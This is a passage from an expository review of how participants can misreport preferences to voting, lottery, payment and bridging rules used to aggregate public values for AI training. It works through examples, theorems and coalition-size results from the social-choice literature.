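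Each participant reports a set of weights on known features instead of voting on these queries directly. The designer uses the weights to work out which option that person would choose in each query. An aggregation rule then turns these choices into a probability that the AI picks the first option. The rule must follow a unanimous vote, and an extra vote for an option must never make that option less likely. Simple majority rule meets both conditions, and so does setting the probability equal to the first option's share of the vote. The designer may use different rules for different queries.

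A person's total benefit is the sum of what they gain or lose on each query. Honest weights put their vote on the right side every time, so false weights can only move votes to the wrong side. Participants therefore don't need to know which queries will come up.

The rule has to ignore how strongly people feel, because otherwise they would have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose that on one query a detailed answer would benefit one person by 5 and harm two others by 1 each. A majority vote rejects it. Adding up the reported benefits and harms would favour it by 5 to 2, but then either opponent could block it by reporting a harm of 10. Ignoring strength of feeling prevents this, but it can lower total welfare when a few people care far more than the rest.

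This design treats each query as a separate issue, so it doesn't need to assume that features can vary independently. It also doesn't require a separate model for each voter. For any result the votes produce, there is a single model that gives each participant the same expected benefit as that result, or arbitrarily close to it, although the model may choose differently on some queries.

The design still depends on separable preferences. A participant might want an AI to treat two political parties alike, but care little whether it jokes about both or neither. For this person, the right answer to one query depends on the answer to the other, and a sum over queries cannot express that. Wojtowicz and colleagues also note that the guarantee weakens if the list of features omits things people care about or if training changes how the model represents responses. They add that the designer has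 to know roughly which queries the AI will face.

### Medians of gains

Shapiro and Talmon propose a system for self-governing communities to make decisions ranging from membership fees to the text of bylaws. It can run on members' phones through Constitutional Consensus, a separate protocol that keeps their records in agreement. The system needs only a measure of distance between options. For texts, this could be a distance in meaning, perhaps with help from a language model, so a community could in principle use the system to write a constitution for an AI.

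Each member submits an ideal option. A member's gain from a proposal is the distance from their ideal to the status quo, minus the distance from their ideal to the proposal. In an ordinary decision with an odd number of members, a proposal's score is the median of the members' gains. The proposal with the highest score replaces the status quo if that score is above zero. Votes stay sealed until everyone has voted, and nobody can change them afterwards. In later rounds, members may publicly propose compromises, which the system scores using the original votes.

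On a line, this gives the familiar median result. If the filter is currently at level 7, the five members with ideals of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10 move it to 5, and each member does best by voting honestly.

With two dimensions, a member can gain by lying. Shapiro and Talmon give an example with three members, a status quo at (0, 0), and ideals at (2.5, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, −1). If everyone is honest, the second member's ideal wins and the first member gains 0.89. But if the first member votes for the distant point (5, −5), the second member's ideal loses its majority. The first member can then put forward their real ideal as a public proposal, which wins that round and gains them 2.69. Voting honestly and then proposing a compromise would have gained them at most 2.24.

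To plan this lie, the first member has to know how the others voted, which the sealed ballot is meant to prevent. Shapiro and Talmon prove that under this procedure no misreport weakly dominates sincere voting, which means that for every lie, some combination of other people's votes would make honesty strictly better.

This is much weaker than strategyproofness, which requires honesty to be at least as good against every combination of other members' votes. Shapiro and Talmon's theorem would still hold if a lie helped in 99 cases out of 100 and hurt in one. Even plurality passes this test in the nine-person vote, because the false vote for B sometimes backfires. In practice, the protection weakens as members can guess more about one another's views, and sealing the ballots doesn't stop them from using what they already know.

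The proof also covers only decisions by simple majority. It works by splitting the other members between the liar's real ideal and the false one, so that the liar's vote is decisive. In a group of five, this puts two people on each side. If a proposal needed four votes, each side would need three people, but there are only four other members. Shapiro and Talmon conjecture that the result also holds for higher thresholds. Until someone proves it, the guarantee does not extend to changes in a community's voting rules or membership, because their system requires more than a simple majority for those.

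## Lotteries, payments and limits on what a lie can gain

Medians and issue-by-issue votes prevent people from gaining by lying only if their preferences have a suitable form. Letting one randomly drawn ballot decide the outcome works for any preferences. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out which other uses of chance do too.

### What chance can and cannot do

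Gibbard studied rules that turn people's rankings into a lottery, which gives each option a probability of winning. A person gains by lying if a false ranking produces a lottery with a higher expected value than their true ranking would, based on how much they really like each option. His theorem shows that such a rule never rewards lying only if it is a mixture of rules that each depend on one person's ranking or let only two fixed options win. To run a mixture, the organisers could pick one of its rules at random, using probabilities they set in advance, and apply it.

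Drawing a ballot from a hat is a mixture of one-person rules. Another of Gibbard's examples draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A voter who submits a false ranking can change the result of that vote only by voting for the option they like less. Suppose that in the nine-person vote on rules A, B and C, the eight supporters of A and B all rank C last. Under the random ballot, A and B each have a 4/9 chance of winning, and C has a 1/9 chance. Under the random pair, B has a 2/3 chance and A has a 1/3 chance, because B beats both rivals and A beats only C.

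Organisers could also draw a pair of options and a person at random, then choose whichever of the two that person prefers. Each option's chance of winning is then proportional to the number of comparisons it wins. This is why A's supporter could not gain by lying in the earlier five-person example when the AI chose in that proportion.

Some mixtures reward lying. For example, a rule that always adopted one person's last choice would reward that person for reversing their ranking. Gibbard's full conditions amount to requiring that, when someone swaps two neighbouring options on their ballot, probability may move only from the option that moved down to the one that moved up.

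Gibbard called his examples unattractive. The random pair may consist of two options that everybody dislikes. If there are at least three options, and the organisers insist that an option never wins when everyone prefers the same alternative to it, the only rules left are lotteries among dictators, which pick one person at random and choose that person's favourite option. The only one of these that treats everyone equally is random dictatorship, which gives each person the same chance of being picked. Ratings do not avoid this result, because *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard 1978) extended the theorem from rankings to any finite set of possible reports.

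The 1977 theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between options, but participants in a value survey often will be. If the person drawn likes two principles equally, the organisers need a rule for choosing between them. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), no such rule preserves both strategyproofness and efficiency in general.

### Random dictatorship in a single model

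Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a person's report matters only if the lottery picks them. A developer applying the rule literally would train a separate model for each participant and pick one at random to answer each user query. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to get the same average effect from one model, assuming that the value a person places on a response is a weighted sum of known features.

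1. For each two-way choice the AI is likely to face, work out which option each participant would pick.
2. Set the target probability of each option to the share of participants who would pick it.
3. Average over all the choices to find how much of each feature, such as caution or brevity, this lottery would deliver.
4. Find the one set of weights with which a model that chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula delivers the same amounts.

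The last step works because different weights produce different amounts of the features, and every achievable combination of amounts, short of the extremes, has some set of weights that produces it.

For example, suppose that caution is the only feature, that 70% of participants want more of it, and that the AI faces two equally common choices, one where the options differ by 1 unit of caution and one where they differ by 2. Random dictatorship picks the more cautious option 70% of the time in both. A single model with a weight of about 0.52 on caution picks it about 63% of the time in the first choice and 74% in the second. The average amount of caution is the same, so every participant does as well as under random dictatorship and has no more reason to lie.

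The Bradley–Terry formula never gives a probability of exactly 1, so the match can only be approximate if the target requires certainty, for example because all participants agree on every choice. The designer also has to fix each participant's chance of being drawn before seeing any reports. Strong training towards high-scoring responses would break the match, because the model in the example would then pick the cautious option nearly every time.

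### Maximal lotteries

Random dictatorship often overrides majorities. If three of five people rank A first, random dictatorship adopts something else two times in five. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, note that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee that an option wins whenever more than half of the voters rank it first.

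Maximal lotteries do guarantee it. Two lotteries can be compared by drawing an option from each and asking a randomly chosen voter which of the two they prefer. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery is more likely to win than to lose this comparison against it. If one option beats every other head to head, the maximal lottery always picks it. Otherwise it spreads the probability over several options.

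Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, is based on this idea. They train a model so that people prefer its responses to those of any competing model at least half the time, rather than fitting a score to each response. Without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result is a maximal lottery over responses. Halpern and colleagues credit the method with optimal welfare guarantees.

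People can manipulate maximal lotteries, however. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, two people rank the options ABC, two rank them BCA, and one ranks them CAB. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 3/5 and B and C 1/5 each. If one of the two people who rank them BCA reports CAB instead, C gets 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. The lie moves 2/5 of the probability from that person's last choice to their second choice, so it benefits them however strongly they feel about the three options.

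Brandt and colleagues cite a finding that maximal lotteries can be manipulated in most preference profiles where no option beats or ties with every other. The probabilities also depend on the size of majorities. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses these lotteries to compare AI models, gives an example in which a small change in the mix of languages shifts the lottery even though no majority changes sides.

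When an option does beat every other, a lie is more of a gamble. Suppose three people rank the options ABC, BAC and CBA, so that B beats both A and C. If the first person reports ACB, the majorities form a cycle and each option gets a probability of 1/3. The liar swaps a certain second choice for equal chances of their first, second and third. The lie benefits them only if they value B less than halfway between C and A. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) proposes a weaker standard that would suit this case, under which a rule need only prevent people from gaining by lying if their strengths of preference fall in a chosen set. Organisers can choose the set for a proof, but participants' actual strengths of preference may fall outside it.

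### Paying for influence

Another approach is to charge people for the effect of their reports. The classic method is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each participant states how much every option is worth to them in money, and the organisers choose the option with the highest total. Each participant then pays

(the best total the others could have had without them) − (the total the others get from the chosen option).

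Suppose the units in the earlier example are dollars, so a detailed answer benefits one person by $5 and harms two others by $1 each. The total is positive, so the AI gives the detailed answer. Without the first person, the others would have avoided a loss of $2, so the first person pays $2. The other two pay nothing, because neither of them changes the result.

If one of the opponents now falsely claims a harm of $10 to block the detailed answer, as in the earlier example, they pay $4 to avoid a harm of $1. The $4 is the total benefit that the other two people lose when the answer is blocked. In general, the payment makes each person's net benefit equal to the whole group's total, minus an amount they cannot influence. Everyone then wants the organisers to find the option with the highest real total, and reporting honestly is the best way to help them do so.

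Haoran Sun and colleagues adapted this method to AI training in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. In their setting, several groups each submit a reward model to a company, which trains one language model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They designed payments that make honest reporting each group's best strategy. Calculating the payments exactly would require finding, for each group, the model that would be best for all the others. This may be feasible for a few corporate clients, but not for a thousand members of the public.

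Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical in real applications. Using payments to aggregate public values also raises objections of principle. The method treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, so a rich person with a mild preference can outweigh a poor person with a strong one. People must also put a price on their moral convictions. Someone who thinks that an AI must never deceive a patient may have no sincere answer when asked how many dollars that is worth. Many consultations also pay people to take part, and they would recruit a very different group if they charged those whose answers changed the outcome.

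### Paying for predictions

Organisers could instead reward answers that look honest, but nobody can check an opinion against the facts. One simple scheme pays a participant whenever their answer matches someone else's. This encourages people to give the answer they expect to be most popular, so anyone who knows they hold a minority view has a reason to hide it.

Dražen Prelec proposed a more careful scheme in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Participants answer a question and also predict what share of people will give each answer. Someone who gives answer *k* receives the score

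log(*x*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + *α* × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ log(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ),

where *x*ₖ is the actual share of people giving answer *k*, *ȳ*ₖ is the (geometric) average of everyone's predictions of that share, *y*ⱼ is the person's own prediction for answer *j*, and *α* is a positive number that the organisers choose. The second part is highest when the person's predictions are exactly right. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

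The first part encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the question is whether an AI should ever refuse a lawful request, and the share of a large population who would say yes is equally likely to be 70% or 30%. A person who thinks yes considers the 70% share more likely and predicts that 58% will say yes, while a person who thinks no predicts 42%. If the real share is 70%, "yes" is more common than the average prediction and scores 0.28, while "no" scores −0.43. If the real share is 30%, the scores are reversed. If everyone else is honest, a person who thinks yes has an expected score of 0.07 for answering honestly and −0.22 for lying.

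The scheme doesn't assume that the question has a correct answer, so it can in principle be used for moral views. However, it assumes that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions about everyone else, and members of moral minorities often have extra information about how rare their view is. If a person who thinks yes has learned that only 30% agree, and the others have not, an honest "yes" scores −0.43 and a false "no" scores 0.28. This person scores higher by lying because their view is rarer than other people think. If everybody knows the real shares, perhaps because the organisers published the results of an earlier round, every answer scores zero on the first part and the incentive to be honest disappears.

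The reward for a good score also has to outweigh the person's interest in the result. A modest bonus might be enough in a large consultation, where one answer rarely changes the result, though the behaviour of German voters suggests that people don't always take those odds into account.

Developers can also reward labelers with influence instead of money. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan that identifies the most accurate labeler over time and adjusts labelers' weights accordingly. This makes sense when labelers check medical facts, but on a question of values, "accurate" could only mean agreeing with a standard the developer had already chosen.

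### Lies that are hard to find

Organisers who cannot remove the reward for lying might hope that a successful lie is too hard to find. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that computational difficulty could provide this protection. They devised the fast method, mentioned earlier, for manipulating the Borda rule and several others. But they proved that finding a successful lie is NP-hard under a version of the Copeland rule that breaks ties by comparing the strength of the rivals each option defeated.

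A rule can be NP-hard to manipulate in the worst case but easy to manipulate in most cases. Later results suggest that this seriously weakens NP-hardness as a protection against manipulation. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved in 2012 that if all rankings are equally likely, and a rule is not close to one of the few unmanipulable ones, the share of profiles that someone can manipulate falls no faster than a fixed inverse power of the number of people and options. Related work found that a would-be manipulator can find a successful lie by trying random ones.

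Not knowing the other reports is probably a bigger obstacle. Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit tested this by training tens of thousands of neural networks to manipulate simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network was given its own voter's preferences but only limited information about the other votes, such as which candidates beat which head to head. The researchers compared eight voting rules by measuring whether the networks could do better on average than by voting honestly.

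Neural networks learned to gain by manipulating the Borda rule, even with limited information. They did much worse against instant runoff, although an ideal manipulator with full information could gain a good deal under that rule. Minimax and Split Cycle, which both rely on head-to-head majorities, were the most resistant to manipulation overall. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the narrowest.

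The result for the Borda rule matters most for AI training, because reward models approximate that rule. A labeler who wants to help one response doesn't need to know the exact votes, and can mark down its strongest rival whenever that rival appears. The results for the other rules don't prove that they are safe. A better manipulator might find a strategy that a network failed to learn, and all these elections were far smaller than a public consultation.

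### The incentive ratio

A different kind of guarantee limits how much a person can gain by lying, even with full information. The incentive ratio of a rule is the largest factor by which anyone can multiply their benefit by misreporting, across all possible profiles. A ratio of 1 means the rule is strategyproof.

Lederer measures a person's benefit by the number of pairs of options that the collective ranking puts in the same order as their own. In the earlier example of the Kemeny rule, the person whose real ranking was BCDA agreed with the honest result on two of the six pairs, and with the result of their lie on three. The lie multiplied their benefit by 1.5, so the rule's incentive ratio for four options is at least 1.5.

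Lederer, who proved that reasonable rules for merging rankings are rarely strategyproof, also worked out how much people can exploit some of these rules. In the table, *m* is the number of options, and the values for the last two rules apply when *m* is at least four.

| Rule for merging rankings | Incentive ratio | With ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Positional scoring rules, such as Borda and plurality | Unbounded | Unbounded |
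| Kemeny rule | Between *m*(*m* − 1)/2 − *m* and *m*(*m* − 1)/2 | 35 to 45 |
| Minimal Compromise rule | *m* − 2 | 8 |

The first row may look worse than it is, because the ratio is infinite whenever someone who agrees with nothing in the honest result can lie and end up agreeing on even one pair. Lederer notes that this is why many scoring rules have an infinite ratio in his proof. Some of these rules allow much larger gains, though. Under the Borda rule, a person can go from agreeing on no pairs to agreeing on about *m*²/4 of them, or roughly 25 of the 45 pairs when there are ten options. Under the Kemeny rule, by contrast, someone who agrees with nothing in the honest result cannot gain by lying.

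The Minimal Compromise rule orders options by the worst position that anyone gives them. Its ratio is the lowest possible among rules that score each option by how often it appears in each position and that respect unanimous comparisons. But the rule would be of little use in a large consultation. If 1,000 people rank ten principles, each principle will probably come last in at least one person's ranking. All ten would then tie, and the tie-break would determine the whole ranking.

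Organisers can do better when the decision is how to divide something. For instance, a developer who trains a model on written principles could let the public decide how often training uses each one. Participants tick the principles they approve of, and a person's benefit is the total share of training that goes to those principles. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that one method for such decisions, the Nash product rule, has an incentive ratio of 2, meaning that a person can at most double their benefit by lying. The rule chooses the division that maximises the product of everyone's benefits, so it never leaves anybody with nothing.

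A lie under this rule usually takes the form of letting others pay. Suppose five people vote on three principles:

- One approves honesty and privacy.
- One approves honesty and brevity.
- Two approve only honesty.
- One approves privacy and brevity.

If all five people report truthfully, the rule gives honesty about 74% of the training and the other two principles 13% each. The first person approves of 87% of this. If they untick honesty, which has plenty of other support, the rule gives honesty 60% and privacy 40%, and they approve of all of it. The lie increases their benefit by a factor of 1.15.

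No lie can more than double someone's benefit. The proof uses the ratio of each participant's benefit under some other division to their benefit under the honest one. Because the honest division maximises the product of everyone's benefits, the ratios for all *n* participants add up to at most *n*. Aziz and colleagues also show that any one person's ballot can reduce the product of the other people's benefits by a factor of at most *e* (about 2.72). The other people's ratios therefore add up to more than *n* − 2, so the liar's ratio must be below 2.

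The bound still holds if people report much more detailed preferences than a list of approvals, as long as each extra share of a principle is worth no more to them than the one before. Aziz and colleagues prove that no rule can have a ratio below 2 if it guarantees every group with a shared favourite an average benefit in proportion to its size, so the bound is the best available for rules as fair as this one. Some rival methods have far worse ratios, which grow in line with the number of voters or options.

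Opportunities to lie can be common even when the ratio is low. In simulations by Aziz and colleagues, someone could gain by lying under the Nash product rule in almost every profile, though never by much. They suggest that such small gains may not be worth the effort of learning how others will vote and working out a lie. That is plausible for complicated lies, but the lie in the example only requires unticking one box and correctly guessing that honesty will be popular.

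## Misreporting by coordinated groups

Most of the guarantees described so far apply when one person misreports and everyone else's reports stay the same. People who agree beforehand on what to report can change several reports at once, so two people together may be able to exploit a rule that no individual can.

### Weak and strong protection

A rule is group-strategyproof if no set of people can misreport together so that all of them gain. Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024) call this the weak form in *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*. A rule has the strong form if no set of people can misreport together so that at least one of them gains and none of them loses. The strong form also rules out cases where someone who is indifferent between the outcomes helps a friend by lying.

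The median on a line has both forms of protection. In the filtering example, with ideal levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10, the median is 5. To raise it, a group needs at least three reports above 5. The people at 6 and 10 already report above 5, so the group must recruit someone whose ideal is 2, 4 or 5. That person prefers 5 to any higher level. The same argument applies to lowering the median, so any group that can move it includes someone who ends up worse off.

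According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), Moulin showed that when preferences are single-peaked along a fixed line, any rule that resists manipulation by individuals also resists manipulation by groups in the weak sense. The same is true when people may rank three or more options in any order, but only because every strategyproof rule is then a dictatorship. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) note in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* that any group that changes a dictatorship's result must include the dictator, who already gets their favourite option.

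### Agreements that benefit everyone

When there are several issues, taking the median on each one protects against misreporting by individuals but not by groups. Suppose three people set the strength of three principles on a scale from 0 to 1. Each wants a different principle at full strength and the other two at zero, so their ideals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each wants the result to be as close as possible to their ideal in straight-line distance.

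Every principle gets one report of 1 and two of 0, so the issue-by-issue median is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from each person's ideal. Nobody can improve on this alone, because one person cannot raise their own principle against two zeros. But if all three report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that becomes the result, and each person ends up at a distance of

√((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.82.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) use these ideals in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* to illustrate a weakness of the issue-by-issue median. If the numbers were shares of a budget, its result of (0, 0, 0) would spend none of it. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) when everyone is honest. No minority can move it arbitrarily far, whereas a single person can do that to a mean. But individuals can gain by lying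 under this rule, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, there is no upper limit on the factor by which they gain. Liars do best by moving their reports towards the issues that divide people most. If everyone did so, the remaining issues would hardly affect the result.

Groups can also gain by misreporting under random dictatorship. Suppose two people have different favourites, A and B, and both rank C second. Each values their own favourite at 1, C at 0.8 and the other person's favourite at 0. If they are honest, each gets their favourite half the time, for an average of 0.5. If both name C, each gets 0.8 for certain.

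In both examples the group includes everyone and nobody loses. Such a group can gain only if everyone would happily exchange the result of honest voting for another. The rule is therefore at least as much at fault as the people who lie, though their ballots still misstate what they value.

These agreements are also hard to keep. If one of the two people breaks the promise and names A while the other still names C, the first gets 0.9 on average and the second gets 0.4. Under any strategyproof rule, nobody gains by keeping a promise to misreport. A group therefore needs trust, proof of how its members voted, or control of their accounts. A secret ballot prevents such proof. Plurality offers less protection against these agreements. In the nine-person vote, the ninth person wanted to vote for B anyway, so B's supporters had no need to check.

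Finding a better rule for several issues is difficult. Tang, Yu and Zhao (2018), in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space*, study people who want the result near their ideal point. With two or more issues and straight-line distances, any group-strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance and adopts a point whenever everyone reports it must be a dictatorship. Chance helps only slightly. If a rule that uses chance meets the same conditions and also shifts its result whenever all the reports shift by the same amount, the result always falls on the line between two fixed people's reports.

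### Gains at other people's expense

Two of the three people in the first example can do better by coordinating without the third. If they both report (1/2, 1/2, 0) while the third honestly reports (0, 0, 1), the medians are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The two are then each about 0.71 from their ideals, compared with 0.82 under the three-way agreement. The third person's distance rises from 1 to about 1.22.

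In vote trading, each partner supports the other's principle in return for support for their own. This works even when each principle is either adopted or rejected, provided that each partner cares more about getting their own principle adopted than about keeping the other's out. A public consultation with many separate votes offers many possible trades, and people outside a trade may never learn why principles they opposed were adopted.

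Random dictatorship limits this kind of harm. A group making up 20% of participants determines the result 20% of the time, whatever its members agree to report. Outsiders may dislike the group's choice, but they still have an 80% chance that one of them is drawn. In the vote-trading example, by contrast, two of the three people determined the whole result.

### How large a group has to be

In a large vote for a single winner, two or three conspirators will rarely change the result because the margin between the leading options is usually too large. If people vote independently and the options are evenly matched, the margin typically grows with the square root of the number of voters, like the gap between heads and tails in a long run of coin tosses. Each member of a group can change the margin by only a few points, so the number of members needed to change the result also grows with the square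 root of the number of voters.

In *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) proved a square-root threshold for scoring rules, which award points by position in each ranking and include plurality and Borda. As the number of voters *n* grows, a group much smaller than √*n* can almost never change the result. If two or more options are tied for the highest expected score, a group much larger than √*n* can almost always choose the winner from among them. In *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, Xia and Conitzer (2008) extended this result to a class containing nearly every common voting rule. Bridging algorithms are a different kind of procedure, and researchers have estimated the necessary group sizes for them by simulation.

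Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, show that a group's chance of manipulating a vote among *n* voters rises smoothly as the group grows from a small multiple of √*n* to a large one. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, finds that under many common voting rules, each extra member adds an amount on the order of 1/√*n* to the chance that some group of that size can manipulate the vote.

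Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, derive formulas for the smallest group that could succeed when all rankings are equally likely. With three options, they give roughly these sizes:

| | 1,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the number of voters | 32 | 1,000 |
| Average size of the smallest successful group, plurality | 15 | 490 |
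| Average size of the smallest successful group, Borda | 27 | 850 |
| Size at which a successful group very probably exists under either rule | 63 | 2,000 |

Thirty-two people out of 1,000 is about 3%, while a thousand people out of a million is 0.1%. Recruiting more participants therefore raises the number of conspirators needed but lowers their share of the total.

The averages count only people who could help the runner-up win by misreporting their preferences. Under plurality with three options, these are people who rank the runner-up second and the leader last, since the runner-up's own supporters already vote for it. They make up a sixth of voters in this model, so an organisation whose members' opinions mirrored everyone else's would need about 90 members among 1,000 voters, not 15. Under the Borda rule, the runner-up's supporters can also help by moving the leader from second place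 to last. A campaign of like-minded people is therefore more dangerous under Borda, which reward models approximate, than under plurality.

### Clear leaders, shared opinions and near ties

If one option is more popular on average, its lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, and so does the size of the group needed to overturn it. Suppose 40% of people favour A, 35% favour B and 25% favour C under plurality voting. For B to overtake A, about 50 of C's supporters would need to vote for B among 1,000 voters, and about 50,000 among 1,000,000.

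Correlated opinions often make small groups less likely to change the result. Slinko, in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*, assumes that every possible tally of rankings is equally likely, which makes people's opinions more alike than independent random votes would be. Under this assumption, the chance that a group of *k* people in an electorate of *n* can change the result is at most a constant times *k*/*n*, where the constant depends on the number of options. Close results are rarer than with independent votes, so a group must be a substantial fraction of the electorate to have a real chance. Large groups can still be effective. Slinko cites calculations that, with three options and no limit on group size, some group could gain by misreporting in about 29% of tallies under plurality and about half under Borda.

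Correlation can also make a vote closer, for example if two blocs of similar size follow opposing leaders. In a near tie, a few voters can affect the result however large the electorate is. If A leads B by ten votes in a plurality election, ten of C's supporters can create a tie by voting for B. Xia models extreme correlation by letting an adversary alter a small fixed share of the votes before the manipulators act. Under many common rules, the chance that even one voter can then gain by lying no longer shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

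Instant runoff often resists manipulation by even very large groups. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, notes that it has consistently resisted such manipulation better than other classical single-winner rules, in both simulated and experimental data. One reason is that some profiles (sets of voters' rankings) contain a super Condorcet winner, an option that more than an equal share of voters rank first in every set of options that includes it. That means more than half of voters against one rival, more than a third against two, and so on.

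A super Condorcet winner is an option that, under honest voting, has more than the average number of first-place votes in every set of options that includes it. Suppose A is a super Condorcet winner, and a group of people who all prefer B to A want B to win instead. While B remains, A's honest first-place votes all come from people outside the group, so the group cannot reduce them. A therefore stays above the average in every round until B is eliminated. Because instant runoff eliminates only the option with the fewest votes, B must be eliminated before A, however many people join the group. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) reports that in real data, super Condorcet winners explain most of the cases in which no group can manipulate instant runoff.

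Durand studies a model in which a fixed share of people hold the same ranking and the rest vote at random. In a very large electorate with three options, that ranking's favourite is safe from misreporting by groups of any size if the share is above one in seven under plurality, one in four under Borda, or zero under instant runoff.

### Groups that don't know how others will vote

The thresholds above assume that a group knows how everyone else is voting. Arribillaga and colleagues consider groups whose members know only one another's preferences and which results their joint ballots could produce. They call a misreport an obvious group manipulation if honest ballots could produce a result that every member likes less than any result the misreport could produce. A misreport also qualifies if it could produce a result that every member likes better than any result honest ballots could produce.

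In the original nine-person vote, B's four supporters and the ninth person form such a group. If all five are honest, the other four can elect A, which all five like less than B. If the ninth person names B instead of C, B gets five votes and wins however the other four vote. The ninth person is the only one who has to lie, but the plan is safe only because B's four supporters have committed their votes.

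Arribillaga and colleagues prove that under plurality, the smallest group with an obvious manipulation contains half the voters, rounded up. More generally, no group smaller than half has an obvious manipulation under any rule that always elects an option ranked first by a majority. Among 1,000 voters, a group that doesn't know how others will vote may therefore need 500 members to manipulate the result without relying on luck, whereas a few dozen could be enough if it did know. Real groups will usually fall in between, because polls, earlier rounds and running totals give them partial information.

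### Choosing several winners by approval

A developer who wants a list of principles could ask people to approve as many as they like and then choose a fixed number of winners. Caragiannis and colleagues study such rules, assuming that people care only about how many of the options they approve win. Under that assumption, choosing the options with the most approvals is strategyproof, given suitable tie-breaking. The assumption doesn't cover people who care more about one approved principle than another, and they may be able to gain by misreporting on their own, as in Collective Constitutional AI.

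Strong protection against groups is impossible even under this favourable assumption. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing *k* of *m* options is both strongly group-strategyproof and unanimous when *k* is between 1 and *m* − 2. Unanimity requires only that a set of *k* options wins if every participant approves exactly those options. The theorem would cover a vote to choose 95 of 275 statements.

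The proof first shows that a rule with both properties could never choose one set of winners when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. If it did, all the participants could report exactly the better set and get it by unanimity, with at least one gaining and none losing.

The next step turns a vote with rankings into a vote with approvals by replacing each person with several stand-ins. One approves the person's top option, another the top two, and so on up to all but the last. All of them also approve *k* − 1 extra options, which fill the other places. If the person could gain by lying about their ranking, their stand-ins could change their ballots together so that some gained and none lost. Strong group-strategyproofness forbids this, so the vote with rankings must be strategyproof. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, one person is therefore its dictator.

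The contradiction arises because one participant can misreport to help another without being worse off. Take the dictator's stand-in who approves only the top option, and suppose they now like two options, *x* and *y*, equally. A second participant approves *x* but not *y*, and a third approves *y* but not *x*. If *x* does not win, the stand-in can make it win by approving only *x*, which helps the second participant. If *x* does win, the stand-in can make *y* win by approving only *y*, which helps the third. Whichever of the two wins, the stand-in can help one of these participants and harm the other.

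The theorem does not rule out the weak form of protection, and some rules provide it. One such rule starts with the options one person approves, then adds or removes options to reach the required number, though few consultations would accept such a dictatorship. How much the lack of strong protection matters depends on how often people are indifferent. Many participants in a long consultation may have no strong view on most of the statements they approve, so a campaign could ask them to withdraw a few of those approvals without giving up anything they care about.

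## How bridging algorithms respond to false reports

Bridging algorithms reward approval from people who usually disagree, so an item's score depends on both the votes it receives and the software's estimate of who usually disagrees. A participant can therefore vote falsely on the item itself, or vote falsely on other items to change which people the software groups them with. Supporters nevertheless often say that these algorithms are hard to manipulate, because like-minded people cannot raise an item's score on their own, however many of them vote.

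### Four ways to score agreement across a divide

Polis, the platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, works out its opinion groups from the votes. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the procedure:

1. Record each "agree" as +1, each "disagree" as −1 and each "pass" as 0. Leave out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, and fill the remaining gaps with the average vote on the statement.
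2. Turn each person's votes into a point on a two-dimensional map, using principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which people differ most.
3. Sort nearby points into groups. Try two, three, four and five groups, and keep the number that gives the most compact and best separated ones. To avoid constant changes, switch to a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row.
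4. For each group, estimate the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (*A* + 1) / (*N* + 2), where *N* is the group's votes on the statement and *A* is how many of them are "agree".
5. Multiply the groups' estimates together.

The result is the statement's group-informed consensus. The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimates, which start at one half when nobody has voted. *Community by Design* (2025) says the formula captures a crucial goal but calls it "largely ad hoc".

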